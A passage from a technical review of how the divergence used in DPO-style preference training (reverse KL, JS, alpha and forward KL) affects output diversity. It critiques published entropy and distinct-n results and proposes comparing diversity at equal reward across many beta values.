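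Zhang and colleagues tested twelve diversity metrics on the task of writing sentences that contain a given set of words. They had language models produce sets of four sentences, then made altered versions by paraphrasing some sentences, shuffling words or nouns, or asking for nonsensical sentences. GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set. Metrics based on word overlap agreed with these ratings on good sentences but often overrated the diversity of broken ones, while metrics based on meaning agreed with the ratings on both.

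GPT-4o's ratings of broken text deserve some caution. Five trained annotators agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average across 70 pairs, but those pairs contained only good sentences. The prompt also told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity, so the result for broken text partly reflects that definition, sensible as it is. This result matters for preference optimization because a penalty that lets a model put more probability on poor answers can make its output look more varied on all four of Wang and colleagues' measures.

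### Two entropy scales for one dataset

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a forward KL term for every token to DPO's loss. It compares this method with f-DPO, using the same Anthropic dialogue data, base model (Pythia 2.8B), top-p (0.95) and number of responses per prompt (25) as the f-DPO paper, but its entropies are on a different scale from that paper's.

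| Predictive entropy | Wang and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (reverse KL) | 12.25 | 3.196 |
| f-DPO with forward KL | 13.01 | 4.708 |
| Best token-level method | | 4.915 |

The two papers' entropy values don't seem directly comparable. They differ by a factor of 3.8 for DPO and 2.8 for forward KL, and neither paper gives a formula, unit or logarithm base. The unit alone can't explain the gap, because converting nats to bits multiplies every value by 1.44. A direct comparison would make the best token-level method look far less diverse than plain DPO.

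An entropy of 12.25 can't be a per-token average in nats, because Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which limits next-token entropy to 10.8 nats. If it is a per-token average in bits, the model would in effect be choosing among about 4,900 equally likely tokens at every step, which would produce gibberish. If it is the entropy of whole responses in nats, a 100-token response would average only 0.12 nats per token, and the model's output would be close to deterministic.

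Zeng and colleagues' entropy values could be per-token averages, but they would be high ones. An entropy of 4.9 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 30 equally likely tokens at every step. Their two highest values can't be entropies over the 25 sampled answers to a prompt, because the maximum for 25 items is 4.64 bits.

The models differ as well. DPO reached a preference accuracy of 59% in Zeng and colleagues' experiment and 67% in Wang and colleagues'. Zeng and colleagues also give no sampling temperature for their entropy measurement. In both papers, forward KL has higher entropy than reverse KL. The increase is 6% in one and 47% in the other, but without a definition of entropy, readers cannot tell from either percentage how much more varied the text is.

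### Measuring meaning

Newer studies try to measure content directly. Many use embeddings, vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together, and average the distance between pairs of responses. The Vendi score uses the similarities between embeddings to estimate an effective number of different responses. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the pairwise similarity matrix, after the matrix is divided by the number of responses. If two of three responses mean exactly the same thing and the third is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89.

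Semantic entropy instead groups responses by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. The walk, run and book answers form three groups, so the entropy is 1.10 nats. If the stroll answer replaces the book answer, it falls into the same group as the walk answer, and the entropy drops to 0.64 nats. Semantic entropy therefore reflects the loss of diversity, while distinct-n and self-BLEU do not.

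Measures of diversity in wording and in meaning often disagree on real models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* sampled 16 responses per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, on 15 tasks. The average embedding distance was 0.32 for the base model and 0.12 and 0.11 for the two fully trained models, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. EAD, which is based on word counts, stayed level or rose. On story writing, one of the trained models had a higher EAD than the base model (0.80 against 0.23) but a lower embedding distance (0.20 against 0.54), so word counts alone would have shown a large gain in diversity.

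*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) finds that the correlation between semantic entropy and metrics such as self-BLEU varies across models and datasets. Wang and colleagues reported no measure of semantic diversity, so the extra variety they measured could come from more ideas, more ways of phrasing the same idea, or more errors.

Measures of meaning and style can give different results for the same texts. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning was almost identical, 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, but the average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. Because the essays cover many topics, differences between topics may account for most of the distance in meaning and hide any loss of diversity within a topic.

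Different measures of content can also give different results. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize and tested it on news articles. Without any training on news, the PPO and DPO versions had similar semantic diversity (0.21 and 0.24). PPO had higher logical diversity, which measures how far the outputs contradict each other (1.07 against 0.95).

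Logical diversity measures diversity of opinion better than word counts do, but it doesn't distinguish different views from incoherence. On prompts about contested topics, the Olmo 3 model trained to reason step by step had 78% less embedding diversity than the base model, yet contradiction between its answers still outweighed entailment, where one answer implies another.

None of these measures shows whether the extra variety is useful. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures semantic diversity only among valid outputs and finds that preference tuning increases it. The tuned models' valid answers are more repetitive, but the models produce enough additional valid answers that overall diversity still rises. Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, roughly measures this useful variety. The Olmo 3 results vary widely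 by task. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83% of the diversity loss remained on an instruction-following test, compared with 38% on a programming test.

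## Diversity results on Anthropic's dialogue data

Wang and colleagues ran their main diversity experiment on Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, which consists of preference pairs from conversations with an AI assistant. They started with Pythia 2.8B, an openly released model with 2.8 billion parameters, and did supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The resulting model was the reference for six f-DPO models: one each for reverse KL, JS and forward KL, and three for alpha divergences with $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The other training settings came from the code that Rafailov and colleagues published for DPO.

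For each test prompt, Wang and colleagues sampled 25 responses with a top-p of 0.95 at temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, following Meta's report on its Llama 2 models. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. If those are 90% for one word and 10% for another, they become about 97.5% and 2.5% at a temperature of 0.6, and about 83% and 17% at 1.4.

### Results at a temperature of 1

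| Divergence | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.021 | 0.151 |
| JS | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.021 | 0.159 |
| Alpha 0.3 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.026 | 0.199 |
| Alpha 0.5 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.028 | 0.206 |
| Alpha 0.7 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.027 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.029 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gives more varied output than reverse KL on all four measures. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 are each nearly 40% higher, and self-BLEU is about 5% lower. The entropy gap of 0.76 is harder to interpret because the paper gives no unit. A gap of 0.76 nats would correspond to about 2.1 times as many equally likely outputs, and 0.76 bits to about 1.7 times as many.

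The six models fall into two groups. JS is almost the same as reverse KL. It is 8% of the way from reverse KL to forward KL on entropy, 4% on self-BLEU, 14% on distinct-2 and 0% on distinct-1. An alpha of 0.3 is already about 60% to 80% of the way, although 0.3 is closer to reverse KL (alpha = 0) than to forward KL (alpha = 1). Raising alpha further adds little.

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-2-large, an older and smaller model, on film reviews. Its entropy was 3.66 under reverse KL, 3.75 under JS, between 4.03 and 4.09 under the three alpha divergences, and 4.12 under forward KL. These values are on a different scale from the dialogue entropies, but the order is the same, and JS is again much closer to reverse KL than to forward KL. This makes it less likely that the order is an accident of one training run.

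The shapes of the losses may explain this. JS behaves almost like reverse KL when responses lose probability, while forward KL and the alpha divergences constrain the model more strongly at equal $\beta$. Models trained with forward KL or an alpha divergence may therefore have stayed closer to the reference model. If the reference model gives more varied text than the trained models, that alone would make the models closer to it look more diverse.

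Constraint strength also complicates the near-tie between JS and reverse KL. JS is the weaker constraint at equal $\beta$, so the JS model may have moved further from the reference, which could hide a benefit that would appear at equal strength. Wang and colleagues report one model per divergence in these tables and do not state $\beta$, so readers can't check either possibility.

### Lower and higher temperatures

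The results at the other two temperatures are in an appendix, which leaves out entropy.

| Divergence | Self-BLEU (0.6) | Distinct-1 (0.6) | Distinct-2 (0.6) | Self-BLEU (1.4) | Distinct-1 (1.4) | Distinct-2 (1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.8667 | 0.0092 | 0.0615 | 0.7975 | 0.0973 | 0.6574 |
| JS | 0.8679 | 0.0099 | 0.0662 | 0.7995 | 0.1025 | 0.6439 |
| Alpha 0.3 | 0.8611 | 0.0136 | 0.0899 | 0.7759 | 0.1107 | 0.6952 |
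| Alpha 0.5 | 0.8579 | 0.0148 | 0.0950 | 0.7603 | 0.1101 | 0.6692 |
| Alpha 0.7 | 0.8563 | 0.0139 | 0.0905 | 0.7537 | 0.1151 | 0.6659 |
| Forward KL | 0.8515 | 0.0142 | 0.0926 | 0.7566 | 0.1233 | 0.7082 |

Wang and colleagues describe the pattern at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4 as similar to the one at 1. That is right for forward KL and the alpha divergences, which are more varied than reverse KL on every measure at every temperature. The JS model, however, is less varied than the reverse KL model on some measures, with a higher self-BLEU at 0.6 and both a higher self-BLEU and a lower distinct-2 at 1.4. Across the three temperatures, JS is more varied than reverse KL in six of ten comparisons, less varied in three and tied in one, and the differences are all small.

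| Change from reverse KL | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS, self-BLEU | +0.001 | −0.002 | +0.002 |
| JS, distinct-1 | +8% | 0 | +5% |
| JS, distinct-2 | +8% | +5% | −2% |
| Forward KL, self-BLEU | −0.015 | −0.046 | −0.041 |
| Forward KL, distinct-1 | +54% | +38% | +27% |
| Forward KL, distinct-2 | +51% | +39% | +8% |

Forward KL's relative advantage over reverse KL on the distinct-n measures shrinks as the temperature rises. On distinct-2 it falls from 51% to 8%, partly because the measure can't exceed 1 and reverse KL reaches 0.66 at a temperature of 1.4.

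The order within the second group isn't stable. At 0.6, the alpha 0.5 model has the highest distinct-1 and distinct-2, ahead of forward KL. At 1.4, the alpha 0.7 model has the lowest self-BLEU, and distinct-2 falls as alpha rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the opposite of what the theory predicts. These reversals are small, but they are often as large as the differences between JS and reverse KL.

Self-BLEU should fall as the temperature rises, because responses should overlap less, and it does for forward KL and the alpha divergences. For reverse KL, however, it rises from 0.867 to 0.880 between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, then falls to 0.798. JS shows the same rise and fall. Looping text might explain this. BLEU counts a repeated phrase only as many times as it occurs in a single reference, so responses that loop on different sentences overlap little, and models tend to loop more at low temperatures.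 Alternatively, the scores at 1.0 may come from a separate calculation, since they are printed to three decimals and the others to four. The unexplained rise of 0.013 is more than six times as large as any self-BLEU difference between JS and reverse KL.

### The effect of temperature compared with the effect of the divergence

Changing the temperature alters these scores far more than changing the divergence does. For the reverse KL model, distinct-2 rises from 0.06 at temperature 0.6 to 0.15 at 1.0 and 0.66 at 1.4. Distinct-1 also rises more than tenfold over that range.

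Switching from reverse KL to forward KL increases distinct-2 about as much as a small rise in temperature. The reverse KL model would match forward KL's distinct-2 of 0.210 at a temperature of about 1.09 if its distinct-2 grew exponentially between 1.0 and 1.4, or about 1.05 if it grew linearly. Distinct-1 gives similar estimates. On self-BLEU, linear interpolation puts the matching temperature at about 1.22, more than halfway from 1.0 to 1.4. These estimates are rough because they use only three temperatures, but the disagreement between the measures suggests that changing the divergence has a slightly different effect from raising the temperature.

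A developer who only wants less repetitive wording can change the temperature of a finished model instead of running training again with a new divergence. But temperature can do little to bring back an answer that training has nearly removed. In the earlier example of a prompt with two good answers, the narrow model gave answer A a probability of 98% and gave answer B and nonsense 1% each. If the three are treated as a single choice, a temperature of 1.4 raises B to only about 3.5%, and it raises nonsense by the same amount. Training with a mass-covering penalty might have kept B.

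The dialogue experiment doesn't test that argument, because none of the four measures identifies separate answers. It also doesn't compare text quality at equal diversity. Preference accuracy involves no sampling, so it is the same at every temperature. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, but sampled the answers only at temperature 0.7. It is therefore unknown whether a model trained with forward KL writes better text at temperature 1 than one trained with reverse KL does at 1.1 or 1.2.

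### What the tables leave out

The most important omission is a row for the reference model. Without it, readers can't tell how much diversity preference optimization removed, or what share of that loss each divergence prevented. If the reference model's distinct-2 were 0.22, forward KL would have preserved almost all of its diversity and reverse KL would have lost about a third. If it were 0.15, reverse KL would have lost none, and forward KL would have made the model more diverse than the reference, perhaps by moving probability to poor answers.

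The reference row would also help to explain the forward KL model, whose 54.3% preference accuracy is only a little above chance. A model that training had barely changed would have similar accuracy, and its diversity would be close to the reference model's. If training barely changed the forward KL model, its lead in diversity might be weak evidence of how the divergence affects a model that has learned the preferences.

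The tables have no error bars, and Wang and colleagues do not mention repeating the training with different random seeds. The same six trained models probably produced the responses at all three temperatures, so the temperatures can't substitute for repeated runs. A model that happened to end training with slightly more varied output would tend to look more varied at every temperature. For example, an alpha of 0.5 gives a higher distinct-2 than an alpha of 0.7 in all three tables, which could be due to the divergences or to chance differences between the two training runs. The gap between reverse KL and forward KL is probably too large and consistent to be due to chance, especially since the film-review entropies differ in the same direction. The differences between JS and reverse KL are too small to interpret without repeated runs.

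The number of test prompts behind the scores is also unclear. Wang and colleagues say they generated responses for each prompt in the test set, but they don't give the count. Every preference accuracy in the main table is a whole multiple of 1/256, which suggests that they measured accuracy on 256 pairs. The number of prompts matters most for distinct-n, which falls as more text is pooled.

Response length could account for much of the distinct-n result. In ordinary text, the number of different words grows roughly with the square root of the length. If the forward KL model's responses were about half as long as the reverse KL model's, its distinct-1 would be about 40% higher even if the writing were equally varied. Looping, as in the JS-trained answer about ribosomes, would also lower distinct-n. Wang and colleagues capped MT-Bench answers at 1,024 new tokens, but they give neither a cap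 nor an average length for the dialogue responses.

None of the three tables includes a PPO model. Wang says in his dissertation abstract that f-DPO balances alignment and diversity more effectively than PPO. On the dialogue data, the comparison with PPO covers only GPT-4's judgments of answer quality, so it doesn't support the diversity part of that claim.

### Later versions and attempts to repeat the experiment

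Wang and colleagues submitted the only version of the preprint on 28 September 2023. A chapter of the March 2025 dissertation is based on the paper as published at ICLR, and its three diversity tables contain the same numbers. The chapter adds no reference model, repeated runs or response lengths.

Wang recommends that practitioners try JS first, because it generally gives more diverse responses than reverse KL and because GPT-4 preferred it. The dialogue tables give little support for the diversity claim. GPT-4's preference comes from MT-Bench, where it chose the JS model's answer in 15% of comparisons and the reverse KL model's in 7.5%, and declared the rest ties. This is some evidence about quality, but not about diversity. If only diversity matters, the tables support choosing forward KL or an alpha divergence. Wang also suggests training several models with different divergences and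 letting users choose, which avoids having to pick one in advance but requires a training run for each.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends starting with reverse KL, switching to JS if the model is too conservative, and trying forward KL if diversity is critical. It warns that forward KL can produce low-quality output. It describes JS as a balanced compromise between the two KLs, but in the dialogue experiment JS was far from the middle on every diversity measure. The guide also numbers the alpha divergences in the opposite direction from f-DPO, with 0 for forward KL and 1 for reverse KL, so using its alpha values in f-DPO would give the wrong end of the range, except at 0.5.

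In *slic-hf*, an independent programmer, somvy, set out to reproduce the paper with GPT-2, using film reviews instead of the dialogue data. The project generated six answers per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and paired high-ranked answers with low-ranked ones to make 3,600 pairs. It then trained models with JS and forward KL as well as the standard DPO loss. Its front page lists the trained models and their training logs but no diversity scores. Such scores would not test the dialogue results, since both the model and the data are different.

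Zeng and colleagues' comparison with token-level DPO comes closer because it uses the same dialogue data and base model. It supports the direction of forward KL's effect on entropy but not the size, because the scales don't match.

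## Diversity compared at equal reward

A model that has learned little from the preference data stays close to the reference model, and usually keeps more of the reference model's diversity for that reason alone. Raising $\beta$, stopping training early or using an ineffective loss can all have this effect. Testing whether a divergence itself preserves diversity therefore requires comparing models that do equally well on the measure that training is meant to improve. The dialogue experiment includes only one clean comparison of this kind.

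### Accuracy on the dialogue data

Wang and colleagues measured preference accuracy for the same six models whose diversity they reported. A model that guessed would score 50%.

| Divergence | Preference accuracy | Implied correct pairs out of 256 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 172 | 61–73% |
| JS | 66.80% | 171 | 61–73% |
| Alpha 0.3 | 59.77% | 153 | 54–66% |
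| Alpha 0.5 | 61.72% | 158 | 56–68% |
| Alpha 0.7 | 57.42% | 147 | 51–63% |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 139 | 48–60% |

I calculated the last two columns assuming a test set of 256 pairs, because all six percentages are multiples of 1/256. With a much larger test set, the chance of all six being multiples of 1/256 would be about one in 3.5 billion. A test set of 512 pairs would also fit, but only if all six counts happened to be even, a one in 64 chance.

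With 256 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points. JS and reverse KL differ by one pair. The forward KL model is hard to distinguish from random guessing, which would get at least 139 pairs right about one time in eleven.

The gap between reverse KL and forward KL is 33 pairs. Both models presumably answered the same pairs, so the significance of the gap depends on how often they disagreed, which the paper doesn't report. Even with the greatest possible disagreement, the gap would be 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real. The 14-pair gap between reverse KL and alpha 0.5 could be as little as one standard error.

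A strong penalty alone does not explain forward KL's low score. Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair has the higher ratio, so a model that moved slightly in the right direction on every pair would score 100%. At 54%, the forward KL model seems to have learned little that carries over to new pairs. One possible cause is that a few extreme pairs tend to dominate an update under the forward KL loss.

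### Comparing the six models

In the dialogue experiment's table, only the JS and reverse KL models have practically equal accuracy, and their diversity is also practically equal.

The evidence for the alpha divergences is stronger. Moving from reverse KL to alpha 0.5 loses 42% as much accuracy as moving to forward KL, and gains 86% as much entropy. Taken at face value, these results make alpha 0.5 preferable to forward KL.

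A developer can also reach intermediate levels of accuracy and entropy without a new divergence, by sending half of the prompts to a reverse KL model and half to a forward KL model. This would give an average accuracy of 60.7% and an average entropy of 12.63. The alpha 0.5 model does better on both, at 61.7% and 12.90.

However, the developer could instead pick one of the two models at random for each response. That raises entropy further, by up to 0.69 nats if the paper measures the entropy of whole responses in nats, which is more than alpha 0.5's lead of 0.27. The result for alpha 0.5 is therefore only suggestive, and it comes from one training run.

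A more relevant baseline would be reverse KL with a larger $\beta$, but the diversity tables contain no such model. For their calibration experiment, Wang and colleagues trained f-DPO models at $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, using the same data and the same six divergences, but they reported neither accuracy nor diversity for those models. Measuring both would have provided much of what an equal-reward comparison needs, with little extra work.

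### Answer quality judged by GPT-4

Preference accuracy is also an indirect measure of alignment, because it shows how a model ranks existing responses, while diversity concerns the responses the model writes itself. MT-Bench is more direct, because GPT-4 compares the answers that two models produce.

Wang and colleagues note that JS did better than reverse KL on this test despite its lower accuracy, but the accuracies differ by only one pair, too little to conflict with the test result. GPT-4 preferred JS in 15% of comparisons and reverse KL in 7.5%. If each of MT-Bench's 80 questions received one verdict, that is 12 wins against 6, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time. If each of the two turns in a question received its own verdict, the counts would be 24 and 12, and that probability would be about 7%.

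GPT-4 also preferred JS to the alpha divergence, and slightly preferred the alpha divergence to forward KL. Among these three, quality fell as diversity rose. This pattern would appear if the more diverse models had learned less, but a real tradeoff between quality and diversity would also produce it.

Many of these comparisons are between weak answers. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the JS-trained model's looping answer on molecular biology over a PPO model's answer. It judged the chosen answer repetitive and badly structured, but more accurate. Such a win is little evidence of how the models would compare for someone who needs a good answer.

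### Reward and entropy on film reviews

The film-review experiment is better suited to an equal-reward comparison because the reward is known. Wang and colleagues used SiEBERT, a classifier that scores how positive a text is, so they could score any output directly. They trained the PPO models on these scores and the f-DPO models on preference pairs.

The main finding is that, at a given reward, f-DPO models diverged less from the reference model than PPO models did, a property that Wang and colleagues call divergence efficiency. This supports f-DPO as a training method, but it can't be used to rank the divergences, because each has its own scale.

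Wang and colleagues also plotted reward against entropy for the f-DPO models, but they do not claim that any divergence gives more entropy than another at the same reward, even over a limited range of rewards.

The experiment's design makes such a claim hard to support because every f-DPO model had $\beta=0.1$. Any curve for one divergence must therefore come from something else that changed, such as the stage of training. A reverse KL model with a larger $\beta$ might lie on or above the forward KL curve.

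### What the objective implies

The reinforcement learning objective itself limits what a new divergence can achieve at equal reward. Reverse KL splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)].$$

The first part rewards entropy, and the second rewards outputs that the reference model finds likely. Suppose $\pi_R$ is the best model under the reverse KL objective, and $\pi'$ is any other model of the same architecture with the same average reward. Then $\pi'$ must have at least as large a reverse KL, or else it would have been the better choice. Rearranging gives

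$$H(\pi') - H(\pi_R)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_R}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

Each nat of entropy gained over reverse KL at equal reward therefore lowers average log-probability under the reference model by at least one nat. If the reference model were uniform, the right-hand side would be zero and no divergence could beat reverse KL on entropy. In practice the reference model is far from uniform, so other divergences can give more entropy, but only by producing outputs that are, on average, less likely under that model.

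Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 20% of the time, a mediocre one 60% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Its average reward is 0.5. The table gives the exact optimum for each divergence, with $\beta$ adjusted so that the average reward is 0.8.

| Penalty | $\beta$ needed | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.30 | 62.2% | 35.5% | 2.2% | 0.748 |
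| JS | 0.64 | 63.8% | 32.3% | 3.8% | 0.777 |
| Alpha 0.5 | 0.31 | 64.2% | 31.7% | 4.2% | 0.781 |
| Forward KL | 0.29 | 65.3% | 29.4% | 5.3% | 0.794 |

The order matches the published diversity results, and here it holds at equal reward. Forward KL gives 6% more entropy than reverse KL, but it also gives more than twice as many bad answers, offset by a few more good ones and fewer mediocre ones. A user who can discard bad answers might welcome that tradeoff, but a company whose chatbot talks to customers probably wouldn't. The highest-entropy model possible at a reward of 0.8 would have entropy 0.807 and give bad answers 8% of the time.

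$\beta$ affects entropy much more than the choice of divergence does. Raising $\beta$ from 0.30 to 1 under reverse KL increases entropy from 0.75 to 0.93 and lowers the average reward from 0.8 to 0.6, while switching to forward KL at equal reward adds only 0.05 to entropy. In this example, if the rewards being compared differed by a few points, one could easily mistake the effect of $\beta$ for that of the divergence.

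The inequality applies to models that reach the optimum of the reinforcement learning objective. But f-DPO fits a fixed set of preference pairs imperfectly, so it can produce models that are worse than the optimum in both reward and diversity. Experiments are needed to show whether some divergences avoid this better than others.

### Jensen–Shannon on thirteen tasks

Go and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing forward KL, reverse KL, JS and total variation on thirteen tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters). Their method, f-DPG, reinforces samples that the model produces too rarely compared with its target distribution.

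In the sentiment task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text is positive, and $\beta$ was 0.1. The target therefore multiplies each text's original probability by the tenth power of the classifier's score. A text with a score of 0.9 gains about 360 times as much weight as one with a score of 0.5.

All four divergences are minimized against the same target, so this design avoids comparing penalties at equal $\beta$. It doesn't equalize reward, because the models end up at different distances from the target. Training with reverse KL gave the highest sentiment score and the lowest entropy, but it reduced only the reverse KL divergence from the target. Training with each of the other three reduced all four divergences that Go and colleagues tracked, and JS did best overall.

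Results on other tasks were less uniform:

- **Including a given word.** Go and colleagues asked for words such as "restaurant" or "Wikileaks". Forward KL did worst, even when they measured the result in forward KL. Reverse KL tended to have lower entropy per token, but they found no significant difference in the diversity of the generated sentences.
- **Balancing gender in biographies.** Reverse KL matched the requirements best and had lower entropy. Forward KL did worst again.
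- **Factual summaries of news articles.** Using T5, a different kind of language model, JS came closer to the target than forward KL did.

Go and colleagues attribute forward KL's trouble to noise in its training signal, the ratio of the target probability to the model's probability, which is occasionally enormous. Forward KL lagged behind the others in reaching the target on several tasks, and a model that has not yet moved far from its starting point keeps most of its original entropy. Some of the high diversity that appears to come from forward KL's mass-covering behavior may therefore be original variety that training did not remove.

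Across all experiments, Go and colleagues found JS on the Pareto frontier of alignment and diversity, meaning that no other divergence beat it on both. Reverse KL was at one end, with high alignment and low diversity, and forward KL was at the other. Being on the frontier is a fairly weak property. If reverse KL scores 90 on alignment and 10 on diversity, and forward KL scores 50 on both, a divergence that scores 60 and 15 is also on the frontier, even though splitting prompts evenly between the reverse KL and forward KL models would give 70 and 30. The frontier result supports JS as a sensible default for f-DPG, but it doesn't establish that JS gives more diversity at equal alignment.

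Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to see whether these differences depend on model size. The sentiment score rose with size, and the order of the divergences stayed broadly the same. Go and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger models, but 1.5 billion parameters is very small by current standards.

In another version of the experiment, the model could represent the target exactly. Its entropy under reverse KL again fell sharply early in training, but then recovered as the model went on to cover the rest of the target. So at least part of the collapse under reverse KL occurs during training and is absent at the optimum. Real preference training often stops early, when the collapse may be at its worst. A diversity comparison at a single training step can therefore favor one divergence because of a difference that longer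 training would remove.

### A claim to improve both at once

Zeng and colleagues report that the second version of their token-level method achieved both higher accuracy and higher entropy than DPO on the dialogue data.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO (reverse KL) | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| Token-level DPO, version 1 | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| Token-level DPO, version 2 | 67.33% | 4.915 |

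Their starting point was an observation about DPO on film reviews. As training goes on, the model's next-token predictions drift away from the reference model's faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones. To slow this, they compute the forward KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position and add it up over the response. Writing $S(y)$ for this sum and $\Delta$ for the usual DPO reward gap, the loss for one pair is

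$$-\log\sigma\Big(\Delta - \alpha\beta\,[S(y_l) - S(y_w)]\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and is unrelated to the alpha divergences. Version 1 uses $\alpha=1$. Reducing the loss lowers $S(y_l)$, which keeps the model near the reference along rejected responses, but it also raises $S(y_w)$. Version 2 blocks the gradient through $S(y_w)$ to prevent that, and uses $\alpha=0.5$. On film reviews, values of $\alpha$ up to 5 gave tighter control of the divergence but made the reward harder to improve.

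If the table is right, version 2 passes the equal-reward test because it is both more varied and more accurate than DPO. Version 1 and DPO have nearly the same accuracy, so they are the table's closest comparison at equal accuracy, and version 1 has much higher entropy.

The DPO baseline is the weak point. Version 2's 67.33% is about the same as the 67.19% that Wang and colleagues reported for DPO. The forward KL f-DPO models in the two papers agree closely, at 54.30% and 54.71%, so a difference in the test is not an obvious explanation. Zeng and colleagues may have had a poorer DPO run. They also describe accuracy as a comparison of generated responses with chosen ones, which is not the usual definition.

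Whatever the cause, two groups' DPO models differ by 7.8 points, which is more than the gap between reverse KL and alpha 0.5 or alpha 0.3 in the f-DPO table. Differences between research groups, and perhaps between runs, are therefore as large as several of the effects discussed here.

The accuracy advantage did not appear in a later test. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of DPO, including the token-level method, on models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote five responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the model was then trained on the best and worst. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, the token-level method scored within about one point of DPO in all four settings. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of questions, the gap was at most 0.6 points.

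Unfortunately, Zhu and colleagues didn't measure diversity, even though their two sets of models had nearly equal quality, as an equal-reward comparison requires. If the token-level models had been more varied, that would have been better evidence than anything in the original table.

### How much beta and training length matter

Zhu and colleagues also show how much the results of plain DPO can change with its settings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with two values of $\beta$, and separately ran DPO until its loss stopped falling.

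| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 34.8% | 26.7% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 41.7% | 30.4% |
| DPO, trained to convergence | 30.7% | 17.9% |

DPO at $\beta=0.1$ gained 4.2 points over the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, and lowering $\beta$ tenfold added another 6.9. Training to convergence erased the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and left the model below its starting point on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues remark that the best settings for DPO barely reduce its loss.

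These results weaken any comparison that uses a single $\beta$ and a single stopping point. Wang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$ for DPO in at least some experiments, and it is also Hugging Face's default. If the best value is ten times smaller on some models, a rival method may look better or worse than DPO at $\beta=0.1$ only because of how well that value suits each method. A single stopping point causes a similar problem because losses that saturate at different speeds reach their best point at different steps.

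The table includes no diversity scores either, so it doesn't show how much variety was lost for the extra quality. None of these four papers reports both reward and output diversity for reverse KL at several values of $\beta$, and the resulting curve is the baseline that every alternative divergence has to beat.

### A test that would settle the question

Comparing diversity at equal reward needs no new theory. A researcher would start from one reference model, train with each divergence over a wide range of $\beta$, and plot reward against diversity for all the resulting models. Whether the plot is informative would depend on several details.

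Each divergence needs its own range of beta, because the same beta constrains the policy with different strength under different divergences. The ranges also have to be wide enough for the rewards to overlap. In the f-DPO table, forward KL and reverse KL differ by 13 points in accuracy, and interpolation cannot compare them at a reward that only one of them reaches.

Testing six values of $\beta$ for each of six divergences, with three random seeds, takes 108 training runs. That is a lot for a small academic group, but a well-funded laboratory could manage it with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. Saving checkpoints during each run would show whether stopping reverse KL training early gives the same result as using another divergence.

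The reward for generated text should be measured on the same samples as diversity, at the same temperature, using a reward model or judge that was not used in training. Preference accuracy can serve as a second measure, but it needs far more than 256 pairs. Detecting a two-point difference in accuracy between two models would take about 4,400 pairs if their errors were independent, and fewer if the models tended to get the same pairs wrong.

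The plot should include two simple baselines, the reference model and the best reverse KL model sampled at higher temperatures. A new divergence has to beat the second.

In the three-answer example, models with the same average reward gave bad answers between 2% and 5% of the time. To account for this difference, researchers would have to report the share of bad answers along with the average reward, or measure diversity only among acceptable answers.

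If the curves for all the divergences coincide, changing the divergence is another way to change $\beta$, and developers can keep reverse KL. If the forward KL or alpha curve lies above the reverse KL curve by more than the spread between seeds, the diversity claim holds over that range of rewards. The curves could also cross, for instance if the alternatives helped at modest rewards but failed at high ones. The f-DPO results hint at crossing, since forward KL and the alpha divergences never reached the accuracy of reverse KL, but models trained at only one value of $\beta$ aren't enough to confirm it.

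## The bound linking calibration error to divergence

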